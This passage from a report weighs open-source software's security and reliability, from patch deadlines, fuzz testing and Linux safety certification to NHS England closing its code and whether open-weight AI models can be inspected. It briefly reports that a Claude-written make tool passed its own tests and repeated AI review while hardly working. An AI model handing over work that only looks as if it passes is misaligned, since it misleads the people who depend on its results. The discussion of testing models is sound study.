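From 2022 the White House budget office required companies selling software to federal agencies to attest that they followed a government standard for secure development. The rule put the burden on the company selling the finished product and did not require separate attestations from the open-source projects inside it. The budget office rescinded the requirement on 23 January 2026, though agencies may still ask for attestations and software bills of materials (SBOMs).

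The office said the old rules were burdensome and put compliance ahead of real security. Kimmich and John partly agree, and would prefer evidence that a machine can check. That criticism is persuasive, but the government has removed the weak requirement without replacing it with a stronger one. An agency that doesn't ask for an SBOM will again struggle to find the affected software when the next flaw like the one in Log4j appears.

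CISA has also lost many of the people who worked on the problem. Black and Tim Pepper have left, along with leading specialists in SBOMs and secure design. CyberScoop also found no sign that a White House initiative to coordinate open-source work was still active. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, replied that the agency still works with partners on open-source security and is hiring faster in critical areas. CISA did publish its guidance in July and respond to the PHP emergency, but it may have lost the ability to help projects between emergencies, which is harder to see from outside. Stenberg doubts that government warnings and guidance make much difference, because people forget them within two years.

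Operators now have less time to patch. A 2021 directive normally gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to patch a recent flaw once CISA had listed it as exploited. An emergency order gave them until 23 December to address Log4Shell, 13 days after the first patch. The deadline for the PHP flaws was Thursday 29 October, eight days after the patch and only days after CISA listed them, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, and Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*.

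Shorter deadlines are a reasonable response to AI that can quickly turn a patch into an exploit. They speed up the last step, installing the patch, where delays caused much of Log4Shell's lasting damage, and they place no burden on the maintainers. But they bind only civilian agencies, so a city's water company can ignore them. Agencies can also miss them, as did the one that Iranian hackers entered in 2022. And an agency cannot install a patch that does not exist yet. If its firewall contains PHP, it has to wait for the firewall's maker to supply the patch, and until then its only way to meet the deadline may be to switch off the firewall's exposed functions.

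## Whether open-source software is reliable enough for systems that must not fail

An agency that switches off part of its firewall to meet a patching deadline gives up some reliability to gain security. Operators of power grids, trains and aircraft often can't make that trade, because an outage can injure people. Outages can happen without an attacker, through a programming mistake, a bad update or a component that nobody maintains any more.

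### Random input at Wisconsin

Since 1988, Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison has tested Unix utilities, the small programs that sort text, compile code or transfer files, by feeding them random characters. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) reports tests of more than 80 utilities on seven commercial versions of Unix and on Linux, as well as the GNU project's free versions. A program failed if it crashed or stopped responding. The group repeated the tests on three systems in 2020.

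| Year | System | Utilities that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Seven commercial Unix systems | 120 of 513 | 23% |
| 1995 | Linux | 5 of 55 | 9% |
| 1995 | GNU utilities | 3 of 47 | 6% |
| 2020 | Linux | 9 of 74 | 12% |
| 2020 | macOS | 12 of 76 | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 15 of 78 | 19% |

In 1995 the free programs did much better than the commercial ones, even when the researchers compared only the utilities that GNU or Linux offered. As possible reasons, Miller and colleagues suggested that companies had to support more customers and more kinds of machine, and that GNU's programmers were skilled and enjoyed the work. They added that a user who found a bug in a free program could write to a named person and use the source code to find the cause, while a big vendor might take a year to release a fix. The tests can't separate these explanations, but the vendors were certainly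 slow, since many of the bugs that the group had reported in 1990 were still in the 1995 releases.

Most of the mistakes were simple. A utility called ctags, for example, copied each line of a file into a fixed-size space in memory without checking whether the line would fit.

Linux had a higher failure rate in 2020 than in 1995, but the 2020 tests, reported in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021), were much harsher. Their largest inputs held about 100 million characters, compared with 100,000 before. Three of the nine Linux failures needed inputs larger than the old maximum, and without them the rate would have been 8 per cent. Linux had therefore probably not become less reliable, but 25 more years of public source code had not made it much more reliable either. Some of the bugs found in the three systems dated from 1994. The 2020 ranking is also weak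 evidence about the effect of openness, because FreeBSD, which came last, is open source, and macOS combines FreeBSD code with Apple's own.

The researchers also tested 14 utilities that volunteers had rewritten in Rust, a newer language that prevents most memory errors, and three of them hung. At least two of the three were using slow methods and would have finished eventually, one of them after an estimated 155 hours.

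*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), the group's latest study, compared ten Linux utilities with versions that Anthropic's Claude wrote from the user manuals. Testing exposed 19 distinct failures in the human-written programs and five in Claude's. But Claude's version of make, a tool that builds other programs, passed its own tests and more than 20 rounds of AI review even though it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this only when they tried to build the Linux kernel with it. A program can survive random input and still not do its job, so these tests measure only one part of reliability, though that part matters for a controller that may receive invalid data from a failing sensor.

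### Defects per thousand lines

Coverity, a company that sold a tool for finding likely defects in source code, published comparisons of open-source and proprietary software for several years. It scanned open-source projects free of charge and compared the results with those from its paying customers' code. In its report for 2012, the open-source projects averaged 0.69 defects per 1,000 lines of code and the proprietary ones 0.68. A year later, the figures were 0.59 and 0.72.

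In the 2012 ranking, whether open-source or proprietary code had fewer defects per line depended on the size of the program. Among programs of 500,000 to a million lines, open-source code had 0.44 defects per 1,000 lines and proprietary code had 0.98. Above a million lines, proprietary code had fewer, at 0.66 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.75 for open-source code.

Coverity had an interest in these results, since they made everyone who used its tool look good. The tool also counted only the kinds of mistake it could detect, and both groups had been using it to remove those mistakes, so the figures partly measure how diligently they fixed what it found. Companies that buy such a tool are also probably more careful than average. The reports are fair evidence that well-run open projects had about as few of these mistakes as well-run commercial ones, but not evidence of how often either kind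 of program fails in service.

### What a safety certificate demands

Safety assessors consider how software was developed as well as how many defects it has. The main international standard for safety-related electronics is IEC 61508, and cars, railways and aircraft have their own standards. The details differ, but a manufacturer generally has to start with written requirements, such as "the breaker must open within 20 milliseconds of a fault signal". It must then link each requirement to a part of the design, to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it. An assessor should be able to find out why any line of code is there. The manufacturer also has to follow a controlled process, in which qualified people review every change, and keep evidence of the testing.

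Assessors rely on all this paperwork because testing alone can't establish very high reliability. The third of IEC 61508's four levels allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of continuous operation. If failures occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is low enough, a tester needs

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ = 30 million hours

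without a failure. That is about 3,400 years on one machine.

Ten thousand identical machines would accumulate the necessary operating hours in about four months, and Linux runs on far more machines than that, so its supporters can cite past operation as evidence of reliability. But the hours count only if the machines run the same version, in the same configuration, for the same kind of work, and if somebody reliably records the failures. A new version of the Linux kernel comes out every nine or ten weeks with more than 10,000 changes, so most of the experience is always with versions slightly different from the one being assessed.

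The Linux kernel has no complete set of written requirements. Its developers accept a change because an experienced maintainer thinks it is good, and many companies test the result in their own ways without tying the tests to a stated purpose. Linux keeps a public record of every change and who approved it, which is better than some manufacturers manage, but the process it records is different from the one that safety standards describe.

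### Attempts to close the gap

In 2019 the Linux Foundation launched ELISA, short for Enabling Linux in Safety Applications, with members including Arm, BMW and Toyota. Its members work out which parts of the kernel a given safety function depends on, how those parts can fail, and what evidence an assessor might accept, but the project doesn't certify anything itself. Some members have proposed adding testable specifications to the comments in the kernel's source code, which would supply some of the missing requirements. The work is slow because the kernel has some 40 million lines and its maintainers have no obligation to help.

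ELISA also warns manufacturers that it can't make their systems safe or take over their legal responsibilities. A company that wants a certificate has to freeze one version of Linux, switch off the features it doesn't need, and produce the evidence itself. Red Hat did this for cars, and in 2025 its in-vehicle system was certified to ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four levels in the car industry's standard. That level may be enough for a dashboard warning, but steering and brakes usually need a higher one.

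Publishing code doesn't prevent certification. ThreadX, a small operating system for embedded devices, already held certificates for the highest levels in both standards when Microsoft gave it to the Eclipse Foundation, which made it open source. But the certified development was done while ThreadX was proprietary, so it is weaker evidence that an open project could earn such certificates from scratch. Ordinary Windows would be about as hard to certify as Linux, so size and constant change seem to be bigger obstacles than the licence.

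### Linux on Mars, and nearer home

Engineers can also build a system that keeps working when Linux fails. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket runs Linux on several flight computers that check one another's results. It has flown more than 500 times. Investigators traced its three best-known losses, in 2015, 2016 and 2024, to a broken strut, a failed helium tank and an oxygen leak, and none involved a software failure. This excellent record reflects the rocket's whole design, including the spare computers, rather than the reliability of Linux alone.

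NASA's Ingenuity helicopter used Linux for navigation on Mars, while two simpler processors controlled the rotors from moment to moment. On its sixth flight, in May 2021, the system lost a single camera image. Every later image carried the wrong timestamp, and the helicopter swayed back and forth as it tried to correct errors that weren't there. It landed safely because its designers had left a wide margin for such problems. NASA had planned at most five flights, but Ingenuity made 72 before it damaged its rotor blades in January 2024, probably because the ground was too featureless for its navigation system to track.

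Less is known about how reliable open-source software is in defence and power. Dahlgren lists warships and missile-warning satellites that run on Linux but gives no failure rates for them, and armed forces rarely publish any. The French grid operator RTE started SEAPATH, an open-source platform that uses Linux to run several substation protection and control functions on shared computers. It is too new to have a long service record.

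### Why a substation can't patch the same day

Operational technology often runs for years without a planned stop, and many operators treat it as unchangeable. CISA (2023) explained why in a fact sheet written with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Treasury. Restarting a system to install a patch may be very expensive, and a new version of an open-source library can break other software that depends on it. The operator may not know the library is there. In some industries a regulator has to approve the patch first, and an update can also take a device out of its certified state.

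The agencies advised operators to reduce the risk immediately, for instance by tightening network controls, and to install the patch once it is approved. They also recommended preparing an emergency procedure for critical flaws and asking suppliers for SBOMs before buying. In January 2025, CISA and its partners in other countries also advised buyers to favour products with a well-documented way of installing patches and upgrades. This advice is useful to a utility buying new controllers but does little for one still using controllers it installed 15 years ago.

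North American rules for important grid systems let utilities delay patches. A utility must assess new patches at least every 35 days, and then has another 35 days to install each one or write a plan for managing the risk without it. The public notice about January's libexpat flaws in the RTU500 came 115 days after the fix. A utility that took the full 70 days after the notice could still have been running the flawed code 185 days after the fix without breaking the rules, and longer with a written plan.

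This is alarming for security. But every patch also changes a working system, and engineers have good reason to insist on testing it first. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers.

### CrowdStrike, and components that disappear

CrowdStrike sells a proprietary security program that runs deep inside Windows, where a crash takes down the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a small file of new detection rules. The rules used 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20. When it tried to read the twenty-first, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. Miller's group had found the same basic kind of mistake in many Unix programs in 1995.

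CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Staff often had to repair them by hand, one at a time. Hospitals postponed operations, some American emergency call centres lost service, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Many customers had chosen to stay one version behind as a precaution, but that setting didn't cover rule files. The company had not released the file to a small group first, a check that would almost certainly have caught the error. It has since introduced staged releases.

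The best-known open-source supply failure was much milder. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu, angry about a naming dispute, withdrew more than 250 packages from npm, the JavaScript repository. One of them, left-pad, was 11 lines long and added spaces to the start of text. Developers of thousands of projects, often unaware that they depended on it, suddenly could not build their software. npm restored left-pad within hours and later made it harder to withdraw packages. Programs that already contained left-pad kept running.

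Abandonment is slower and more common. Ingress NGINX, a component that directs incoming traffic to programs running on Kubernetes, was very widely used when its developers announced in November 2025 that they would stop maintaining it the following March. For years only one or two people had worked on it, in their spare time. Existing installations kept working, but nobody was left to fix new flaws. Organisations had about four months to replace it, which is little time for a hospital and not enough for many industrial operators.

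Owners drop proprietary products too, and their customers then lack the right, which an open-source licence gives, to have someone else maintain the code.

CrowdStrike's failure was so damaging because one company could change millions of running machines at once. An open-source program that updated itself in the same way could cause the same damage. In January 2022 the developer of colors, a popular JavaScript component, deliberately released a version that printed gibberish in an endless loop, which broke projects that automatically accepted new versions. For a system that must not fail, who controls the timing of updates matters more than whether the source is public. Open source gives the operator that control by default, but many products built from it remove it.

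### Proving that code works

Formal verification uses mathematics to check a program's behavior in every possible case, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tries. Engineers write a precise statement of what the program should do, called a specification, and a mathematical model of how its code behaves. They then prove that the code always meets the specification, and a separate program, the proof checker, confirms every step.

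The best-known example is seL4, an open-source microkernel. A microkernel is a small operating-system core that runs drivers and other services as separate programs, so one can crash without stopping the rest. CrowdStrike's program could not have brought down such a system so easily. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 for each line it covers. Verification took about 20 of the project's roughly 25 person-years. The proof rules out whole classes of error, including the array mistakes that crashed ctags and Windows.

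Formal verification was so expensive that almost nobody could afford it for ordinary software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this, because it doesn't matter if a model writes a nonsensical proof when the checker will reject it and make the model try again. He was largely right within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

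The method started from existing fuzz tests, each aimed at one entry point in a library. Claude turned the tests into specifications and proved that no input below a set size could make the compiled program crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from a Russian open-source news site. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat.

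### What the proofs leave out

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees for the 123 verified libraries apply only to 239 entry points, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. They do not cover a product that calls a library in another way or compiles it for another processor. The security firm Zellic has begun verifying software for the x86 processors that most servers use. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a proof covering one complete x86 program and calls x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V.

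The no-crash proofs also don't establish that a library gives the right answer. A version of libexpat could read every voltage in a file as zero without crashing. To rule that out, someone has to write down what correct reading means, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this has become the hard part now that AI can do much of the proving. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point is sound. Safety assessors have the same problem with Linux, because no one can prove that a program meets unwritten requirements.

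Even a full specification depends on assumptions about the machine. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors are correct, that the 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel work correctly, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The guarantees also differ between processors and configurations, so a buyer has to check which ones apply to a particular product.

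In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved. This would only require vendors to give up a good slogan. Researchers used to spend years on each proof and stake their reputations on its being worthwhile, and other experts then examined it. AI can now produce proofs far faster than anyone can check whether they prove anything useful. Keles is still optimistic about formal verification.

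Because Claude's proofs concern compiled code, the same approach could work on proprietary products. Hitachi Energy could in principle commission a proof for the RTU500's firmware, based on its own compiled copy of libexpat and how its controllers call the library. It would have to redo the proof after every update. Without such a proof, a power company can't assume that the existing one for libexpat covers its controllers.

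## Whether governments should publish the code they write

A government has to decide whether outsiders may read the software it writes, just as Hitachi Energy does with the firmware in its controllers, but taxpayers have already paid for the government's software.

### The rules in Britain and the United States

British departments have to publish new code unless they have a good reason not to. The rule appears in the Service Standard, which government digital services have to meet, and in the Technology Code of Practice. It is meant to let public bodies reuse each other's work, to avoid dependence on one supplier and to let outsiders examine the code. The Service Standard, as quoted in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (Eden, 2026), allows few exceptions. A team may hold back code that would reveal an unannounced policy, but has to publish it soon after the announcement. It may also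 keep some security-sensitive code closed, such as code that protects against fraud.

The American rule was weaker and has lapsed. In August 2016 the White House budget office told federal agencies to release at least 20 per cent of their new custom-written code as open source, with national security systems exempt. An agency could meet the target by publishing only code that nobody wanted. The target was part of a three-year pilot that ended in 2019, and government auditors found that year that the Defense Department had not met it. The SHARE IT Act, which became law in December 2024, requires agencies to share custom code with one another but not with the public. Some agencies, including CISA, still publish code by choice.

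### NHS England closes its repositories

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, broke with the British rule in 2026. On 29 April it sent its teams a guidance note called SDLC-8. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026), the note required every repository to be private from 11 May unless a team could show an "explicit and exceptional need" and the Engineering Board approved. Teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption. The note cited Anthropic's Mythos as an example of an AI model that can take in and reason about large amounts of code. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary.

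HSJ's *NHSE locks down ‘open source’ code over Mythos AI fears* links NHS England's order to researchers' discovery that Mythos could expose "pretty severe" vulnerabilities in commonly used software. The Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit with early access to the model, had found and reported vulnerabilities in the health service's open-source software. Its director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, warned that they could seriously affect services the public uses, but said that restricting access to the code would not improve security.

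NHS England had a stronger case for closing all its repositories at first than most critics acknowledged. It knew of some serious flaws and could not find out within a few days which repositories contained others. At the end of May, a directory of public-sector code listed 1,287 repositories under NHS England. If an engineer needed two hours to check each one, the job would take about 2,600 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. In an emergency, it is reasonable to close every repository, as long as the safe ones are then reopened. Saif Abed, a health cybersecurity adviser, called the order "a sensible temporary step", but expected NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it.

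Terence Eden, who used to run open technology policy at NHSX, the health service's former digital unit, thought the order was a gross overreaction. He wrote that most of the repositories held data sets, guidance, research tools, internal tools and web page designs that could not realistically lead to a security incident. NHSX had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app as soon as the app became available, and Eden says this caused no security incidents, even though hostile states were watching.

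Eden also argued that it was too late to withdraw the code, since other people had already copied everything. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for publicly funded code to be open, makes the same point in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) and adds that attackers can still probe the live services. The argument about copies is a good one against withdrawing old code, because an attacker with a copy can find the flaws that existed in May until NHS England repairs them. But it doesn't apply to new code, because the copies go out of date as programmers change the private versions, and closure does hide code that nobody has published yet.

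The volunteers' archive gives some support to Eden's description. List (2026), in *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)*, browsed the repositories that several British public bodies had withdrawn and found "flotsam and jetsam", such as website code, climate software and programs for producing statistics. List did not audit the code for flaws.

Nobody has established how many repositories NHS England closed. Kimmich and John write that by 17 May the reported figures ranged from nearly 200 to over 850. The lower figure matches the count in Eden's *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*. NHS England spreads its code over several GitHub accounts and closed only part of it, so people may have counted different accounts or treated abandoned projects differently.

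### The guidance of 14 May

On 14 May the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for departments' online services, and its parent department published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. They rejected NHS England's policy without naming the organisation. They said that code should stay open by default, and that departments should not let "private by default" hide that nobody is maintaining a system properly.

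GDS conceded that publishing source code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty", especially where maintenance is weak, but held that slow repair matters more. Suppose a department takes 90 days to repair a flaw, and an attacker needs 10 days to find it with the source and 20 without. Closing the code shortens the period of danger from 80 days to 70. Repairing the flaw in 15 days would leave five days of danger with public code and none with private code. Faster repair helps far more than secrecy in this example, but secrecy still helps a little, and it would help much more if the attacker needed 200 days without the source.

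Before a team publishes a repository and runs the system built from it, GDS expects the team to have:

- a named owner and a plan for maintenance
- a monitored address for reports of vulnerabilities, and a process for sorting them
- no passwords, keys or sensitive operational details in the code, with controls that stop anyone adding them
- evidence that the design is secure, for example that each part of the system has only the access it needs
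- automatic checks for vulnerable dependencies and leaked secrets
- agreed deadlines for repairing serious flaws, and proof that the team meets them
- a clear label on any code that nobody maintains, and an owner for any service that still runs on it

A team that falls short of the standard has to find the staff or retire the system, and may not make the code private instead. Once it meets the standard, it may keep code closed if publication would create a specific, credible route to harm. It has to write a short threat model identifying the attacker, what publication would add to the attacker's abilities, and a realistic path to harm. Each exception should be narrow and expire unless somebody approves it again.

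The table applies this test to two invented repositories whose teams both meet the minimum standard. One holds the web pages that help patients find a clinic and its opening hours. The other holds the rules that flag suspicious claims for free prescriptions.

| Question | Clinic finder | Prescription fraud rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | Someone who wants to deface the site or disrupt it | An organised group making false claims |
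| What does publication add? | Very little, since every visitor's browser already downloads much of the code | The exact limits, for example that staff review any address with more than 30 claims a month |
| What is the path to harm? | None that depends on having the source | The group makes 29 claims from each address and staff never look at them |
| Decision | Publish | Keep the rules closed and review the decision after a year |

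The fraud team should keep secret only what it has to. It can put the limits in a separate private file and publish the program that reads them, since another agency might want to use it. Secrecy works well for the limits because a fraudster who experiments on the live system risks being caught. Swire made the same argument about hidden alarms. If the team also changes the limits often, an old copy soon loses its value.

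The test makes sense for teams that meet the standard, but less sense for teams that don't. A hospital service with a serious known flaw and too few engineers can't be retired immediately, and hiring takes months. GDS could have allowed such a team to close its code for a fixed period while it repaired the flaw, with a date for reopening. Without that option, NHS England had to either break the guidance or keep code public that it thought was dangerous. GDS rightly warned that closure can become a "one-way door", because private code drifts away from what is safe to publish, but publication is even harder to reverse.

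A shortage of engineers may well have been part of the problem. In December 2025 NHS England had removed its open-source policy pages. A spokesperson called this a regular clean-up, but a source told the trade site Digital Health News (*NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*) that the organisation had security concerns and did not believe it had the capacity to maintain open-source software. If the source was right, weak maintenance as well as Mythos contributed to the decision to make the code private, and that decision did nothing to improve maintenance.

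### What has happened since September

NHS England has not reversed the policy. Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, wrote on 23 November that at least 152 more repositories across four organisations linked to the health service had disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September. About a third of those organisations' repositories have disappeared since May. The missing repositories include code for vaccination and screening, standards for exchanging data between systems, and the programs that produce health statistics. Näder works for FSFE, and a repository missing from its old address may have moved or been deleted for an ordinary reason. But a policy that is still expanding after six months is plainly no longer a temporary measure, and no public threat assessment of the kind Abed wanted has appeared to justify it.

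Other departments have chosen to publish their code. The housing ministry released the code of its data system for Homes for Ukraine, the scheme that places refugees with British hosts, and its lead developer explained the decision in September (Stevens, 2026, *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source*). GDS can publish guidance but has no evident power to enforce it. Eden suggested giving GDS a veto over decisions like NHS England's, while Kimmich and John argue that a standard needs an authority willing to enforce it.

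The best evidence so far for NHS England's side of the argument came in November. *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the security company ControlPlane used Anthropic's Claude models to scan 349 published codebases from 33 British public bodies and found problems in two-thirds of them. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) puts the number of serious flaws at more than 100. In the worst case, the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, left a working login for its Microsoft systems in a public repository for 18 months. Anyone who found it could have opened all of the agency's SharePoint sites, where staff keep shared documents.

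In that case publication gave attackers a login, which is more than "modest" help. The Planning Inspectorate had broken the rule against putting secrets in any repository, public or private, so GDS can fairly answer that the agency failed the minimum standard. But if many teams fail it, a policy of openness by default will keep making their mistakes public. Closing the repository would not have solved the problem, because anyone who had copied the login could use it until the agency cancelled it. The useful remedies are an automatic scan that blocks secrets before publication and a quick way to replace any that get through. It also took an outsider to notice the login, and he could see it only because the repository was public.

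The UK government has begun searching its own systems for flaws. The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reported on 1 December that AI models had found 1,300 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) describes the work as a trial. The figure covers government systems in general, so it does not show whether departments that publish their code have more or fewer flaws. Each department still has to fix the flaws found in its systems, whether or not it publishes its code.

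### Swiss Post's voting system

In February 2019 Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, published the source code of a new internet voting system developed by the Spanish company Scytl. Federal rules required publication before a canton could offer such a system to all its voters. Swiss Post set conditions for access that many researchers would not accept, but copies soon circulated without those conditions.

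The system had to keep each vote secret and still prove that the count was right. A voter's computer encrypted the vote. Several servers then took turns shuffling and re-encrypting all the votes, so that nobody could connect a vote with a voter. A dishonest server could replace some of the votes during the shuffle. To prevent this, each server had to prove mathematically that the same votes came out as went in, and auditors could check the proof without learning how the votes had been shuffled.

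These proofs depend on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. In a simplified form, a server commits itself to a number m by choosing a random number r and publishing

C = gᵐ × hʳ

where g and h are fixed public values. C does not reveal m, and the server cannot later pretend that it chose a different number, as long as it does not know the x for which h = gˣ. If it does know x, then C is the same as g^(m + xr), and any other pair of numbers that gives the same total will also fit. With x = 3, a server can commit to m = 5 using r = 2, and later claim that it chose m = 2 using r = 3, because 5 + 3×2 and 2 + 3×3 are both 11.

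In March 2019 Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed that the published code let a server generate these values in a way that could reveal x to it. Such a server could have changed votes and still produced a proof that passed every check. Other researchers found the same flaw independently. Swiss Post replied that an attacker would have needed control of its servers and help from several insiders. That was probably true, but the proofs existed so that voters would not have to trust the insiders. Swiss Post also said that the flaw had first come to light in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. A paid and accountable vendor therefore left a critical flaw only partly repaired for two years, until publication of the code forced it to act.

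The researchers soon found two more flaws. One was in the proof that the servers had decrypted the votes correctly. The other weakened the check voters use to confirm that the system has recorded their choice, and it also affected an older Swiss Post system that four cantons were already using. The authorities found no sign that anyone had manipulated a vote. Swiss Post withdrew the older system before the national vote in May and later abandoned it. Because the Swiss code was public, the New South Wales electoral commission in Australia learned, days before a state election, that its own Scytl system shared the first flaw, and had to repair it.

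Swiss Post bought the rights to Scytl's online voting code in 2020 and took over its development. Federal rules that came into force in 2022 require Swiss Post to publish the code and design documents. Anyone may study, change and run the code for non-commercial purposes such as research, but the licence is not open source. The Federal Chancellery, which supervises the trials, now chooses the independent experts who examine the system. Previously, the examiners worked for the supplier's side. Swiss Post pays up to 250,000 francs for a report of a way to alter votes undetected, and invites the public to attack a test copy. Three cantons resumed trials in June 2023, and no more than 30 per cent of a canton's voters may take part.

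The Swiss Post case is good evidence for publishing code while a government can still delay the launch, provided that it offers rewards for finding flaws and that experts read the code. It is weaker evidence for publishing all government code, because few experts would volunteer to review routine software such as a ministry's payroll program.

### Why the losers have to be able to check

With most government software, someone can notice a wrong result. A taxpayer can recalculate a bill, and an engineer can see that a pump has stopped. In a secret ballot, voters know only their own votes, so nobody can tell from their own knowledge whether the total is right. The government running the election may also be competing in it. The winners have little reason to question the result, so the evidence has to satisfy the losers, who may believe that their opponents control the computers.

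Publishing a voting system's code lets the losing party's experts look for mistakes or tricks, but it does not prove that the servers ran that code during the election. In 2006, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack, of the US standards agency, proposed a stricter requirement called software independence, which means that an undetected error in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. Paper ballots meet it easily because people can recount them by hand. Internet voting has to rely on proofs like Swiss Post's, which a losing party can trust only if its experts can study the design and, ideally, write their own program to check the proofs.

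Even when a government publishes its voting software, most voters have to trust experts to check it. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge, and it found that the voting machines used in 2005 had not allowed this. Publishing the machines' source code would not have met the court's test, since very few voters could have read it. Switzerland lets specialists do the checking for everyone else, which requires the code to be published. In a country that keeps paper ballots and recounts a sample by hand, the losing side has much less need to see the counting software.

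## Whether a government can trust an open-weight model as it trusts open code

Experts found the flaw in Swiss Post's voting system by reading its code. An agency that downloads an open-weight AI model, perhaps to translate documents or help its programmers, can't check the model that way. The agency can keep, copy and run the file on its own machines, but most of the file is numbers that no person wrote.

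### What the agency downloads

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one that includes the weights, a tokenizer (which divides text into the pieces the model works on), a full description of the model's architecture and enough code to run it on any input. The release need not include the training data or training code. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) says people were falsely promoting such models as "open source". It also notes that open-source licences were designed for code, whereas weights are a kind of data.

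The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review that dozens of governments support. An earlier edition compared an open-weight model to a proprietary desktop program such as Microsoft Word, and a fully open model, with public code and training data, to Firefox or Linux. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* drops the comparison but keeps the distinction, and calls "open-weight" the more accurate name for most publicly released models.

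The comparison with Word is right in that users can run an open-weight model but don't have the material that went into it. But it understates what open weights offer, because anyone with the skill can retrain them, and many licences allow it. It also makes fully open models seem more like open-source software than they are, because reading a model's training data is not much like reading a program's source code. The table compares them on four tests that matter to an agency.

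| Test | Open-source code | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reader understand it? | Yes, with skill and time | Only parts of its behaviour | Only parts, but readers can search the training data |
| Can anyone check its origin? | Often, from the record of changes and reproducible builds | Only that the file is the one the developer published | In principle, by repeating the training |
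| Can someone locate and repair a flaw? | Usually, often in a few lines | By retraining, with uncertain side effects | By retraining, sometimes after finding the data responsible |
| Can they share the repair? | Yes, as a patch that others can read | Yes, as new weights that others have to test | Yes, with the data and code behind the new weights |

### Why nobody can read the weights

Take the program that looks for suspicious prescription claims. A programmer can write a rule that flags any address with more than 30 claims a month, and an inspector can find the number 30 in the code. A tiny model might learn the same rule from past cases as

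score = 0.1 × claims − 3

and flag every address with a score above zero. The inspector can still work out that the limit is 30.

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, then multiplies them by weights and combines the results through dozens of layers. The last layer gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion weights, which would take more than 21,000 years to read at one per second.

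Length is the smaller problem, since no one person can read all of Linux either. Programmers divide Linux into named parts and write them so that colleagues can follow the reasoning. Training instead sets a model's weights through many tiny adjustments that improve its predictions of the training text. Nobody decides what a particular weight is for, and the same one may contribute to answers about French verbs and about encryption. Reverse-engineering doesn't help as it does with compiled software, where an engineer can try to recover something like the original source code, because a model's rules never existed in readable form.

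Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, can uncover some of what a model has learned. In 2024, Anthropic researchers identified patterns of activity in one of the company's Claude models, including one that responded to insecure code. When they strengthened that pattern, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow. Anyone who has a model's weights can look for patterns like this. But the researchers identified only a small part of what the model had learned, and no method yet gives an inspector grounds to conclude that the rest contains nothing dangerous.

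Testing is more practical, and having the weights makes it much more powerful. Suppose at some point in a task a model has a 2 per cent chance of recommending an unsafe command. A tester who sees only its answers has an 82 per cent chance of missing this in ten tries. A tester who runs the model locally can read the 2 per cent directly from its output probabilities. The agency can also be sure it is using the same copy it tested, whereas a company that offers a model as an online service can replace it at any time.

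### Where the model came from

A digital fingerprint can confirm that an agency has the same file the developer published, but not what the developer trained the model on. For the equivalent of a reproducible build, an outsider would need the training data and code and would have to repeat the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. Even then the weights would probably differ slightly, because processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

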